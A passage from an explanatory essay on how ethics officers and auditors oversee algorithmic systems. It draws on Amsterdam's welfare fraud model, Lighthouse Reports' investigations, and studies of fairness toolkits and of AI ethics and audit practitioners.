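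In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) asked 30 practitioners to develop a model and compared how they worked with and without toolkits. The toolkits could draw attention to unfair outcomes, but they could also lead people to focus on the harms the software measured and neglect others.

Amsterdam's team chose one of many measures of bias for a considered reason, but focusing on it left other differences unresolved. A toolkit could have calculated the figures for parents in seconds, but someone first had to think of parents as a group that the model might treat badly.

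### Access to the model and authority to stop it

An officer needs access to check a model and authority to act on the results. Amsterdam's analysts had the model, the applicants' data and the investigators' findings. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the city gave outside journalists the model and its documentation, but data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. The journalists therefore sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned totals for each group.

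This arrangement allowed an outside check without exposing personal data, but the journalists had to trust the city not to return false figures. They saw no sign that it had. However, they found that the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results, partly because it could no longer recreate the original split between training and test data. An officer who keeps a copy of the test data, as in the hiring example, can avoid this problem.

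Other public bodies didn't look for bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency CNAF said it had never audited its model for bias. Outside investigators found bias in Rotterdam's model, and the city suspended it.

The people who advised Amsterdam had access to the project but much less authority over it. The Participation Council called for the project to end more than a year before the pilot, but the city continued. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting the data by nationality could disadvantage migrant women. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved the project. City council members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. An elected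 official eventually stopped it.

Ethics staff in companies often have to rely on persuasion. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They found that companies organised work around product launches and that ethical goals were hard to express in the metrics managers used to judge success. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships these workers depended on. Raising a concern could put their careers at risk, especially if it might delay a launch.

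More recent work suggests that better software alone won't solve this. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2025), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems and reviewed 435 tools. Many of the tools help auditors set standards or evaluate a system, but they offer less support for discovering harms or holding an organisation responsible for them.

None of these interview studies measures how many ethics officers can inspect a model directly or delay its release, and there seem to be no reliable figures for 2025 or 2026. There also seems to be no controlled experiment in which working ethics officers audit models with and without explanations.
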